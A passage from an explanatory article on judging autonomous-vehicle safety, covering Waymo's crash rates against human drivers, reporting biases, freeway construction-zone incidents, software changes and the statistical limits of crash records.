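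The result depends heavily on how the researchers judged the descriptions. Across all Level 4 vehicles, they classed only 22% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless cars, counting every crash would multiply their rate by about 4.5 and put it roughly 45% above the human rate. That comparison would be unfair because it would include every scrape involving Waymo's cars but only the human crashes that reached the police. There is probably also an error in the opposite direction, because people fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would report. This makes the human rate look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

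Waymo analysed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*, November 2026). We can't compare this directly with the 68%, because many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Waymo also chose its own human benchmark, but the independent study also found a large reduction with a different method, so the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

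Chance can't explain the reduction either. At Kalra and Paddock's national rates, human drivers would injure about 200 people in 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 37, and allowing for random variation, the true reduction would be between about 75% and 87%. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

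Both comparisons use ordinary human drivers as the baseline, including drunk and distracted ones. They are strong evidence that replacing average drivers with these cars on these roads reduces crashes, but they don't compare the cars with the attentive driver described in the Chinese standard.

### New software, new cities and new roads

Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied in driverless operation. Events on American freeways show why this limit matters. Claims Journal reported that earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It later resumed the service, but on 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused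 driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported on 18 November that its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

This is consistent with the 82%. Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not include them. They also happened after June, when the company's analysis ended. A car may drive into road closures and endanger workers many times before it hits one, and crash records would not show the danger until then.

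A good average can also hide a poor result on one type of road. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, and freeways make up 1% of its miles. If its crash rate on those freeways were ten times the average human rate, it would still have 72% fewer crashes overall. If the company then expanded its freeway service, its overall crash rate would rise even with the same cars and roads.

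Even a separate record for freeways might provide little evidence about construction closures. If a fleet has driven 2.7 million freeway miles and meets a closure every 10,000 miles, it has met 270 closures. If it crashed at none of them, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is still 1.1% per closure, assuming the closures were independent.

New cities raise the same problem as new roads. A record from Phoenix contains little snow and no trams on narrow medieval streets, and the mapping networks described earlier did worse in cities they had not been trained in. The record still provides some evidence about a new city, because much of driving is the same everywhere. To use it, a company has to identify which features of the new city matter, check how common they are, and test its cars on those they have rarely encountered.

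The software also changes in the meantime. Suppose a fleet's 270 million miles are divided equally among twenty versions. The latest version then has 13.5 million miles, and even with no deaths, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of about 20 times the human death rate. Nobody would believe a rate that high if the earlier versions did well and the changes were small, but that confidence depends on a comparison between versions, which the company has to justify. The freeway recall is a reminder that an update meant to improve one behaviour needs its own evidence.

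### What crash records leave out about perception

A car can enter a closure because its detector missed the cones, because the car detected them but misjudged what they meant, or because its map was out of date. We can't tell which from the fact that it drove in. The same is true of other incidents Claims Journal mentions, in which Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses and self-driving cars got in the way of emergency crews.

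Good records are equally ambiguous, because detectors of very different quality can produce the same crash rate. If a detector overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of those misses ends in a crash, the car hits one pedestrian in 10 million. A detector that overlooks one in 100 produces the same crash rate if only one in 100,000 of its misses ends in a crash. Its misses might lead to crashes less often because the car drives more slowly, has a second sensor, or meets pedestrians who jump out of the way. A company that moves the worse detector to a faster car could see many more crashes, which it could not have predicted from the old record.

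Monitoring in the field can fill this gap only if the cars record suitable data. The EU regulation requires an automated driving system to log collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and requests for remote help, among other events. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, it may log nothing. A company that keeps only recordings triggered by such events collects another enriched set, which leaves out many of the misses the company most needs to know about. To estimate the miss rate, it also has to save randomly chosen moments and have people label them.

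Injuries are too rare to reveal a bad update quickly. If a fleet injures about 14 people per 100 million miles and an update doubles that rate, the fleet must drive around 65 million miles with the update for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Near misses and hard braking are much more frequent, so they can reveal a change sooner if the company has checked that they rise and fall with injuries.

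Outside researchers depend on what companies have to report. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow and suggest improving the national data on crashes and mileage. In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form focused on safety-critical information. Shorter reports are less work for companies, but researchers will still need the number of miles driven on each type of road and enough detail to tell a scrape from a crash that a person would have reported.
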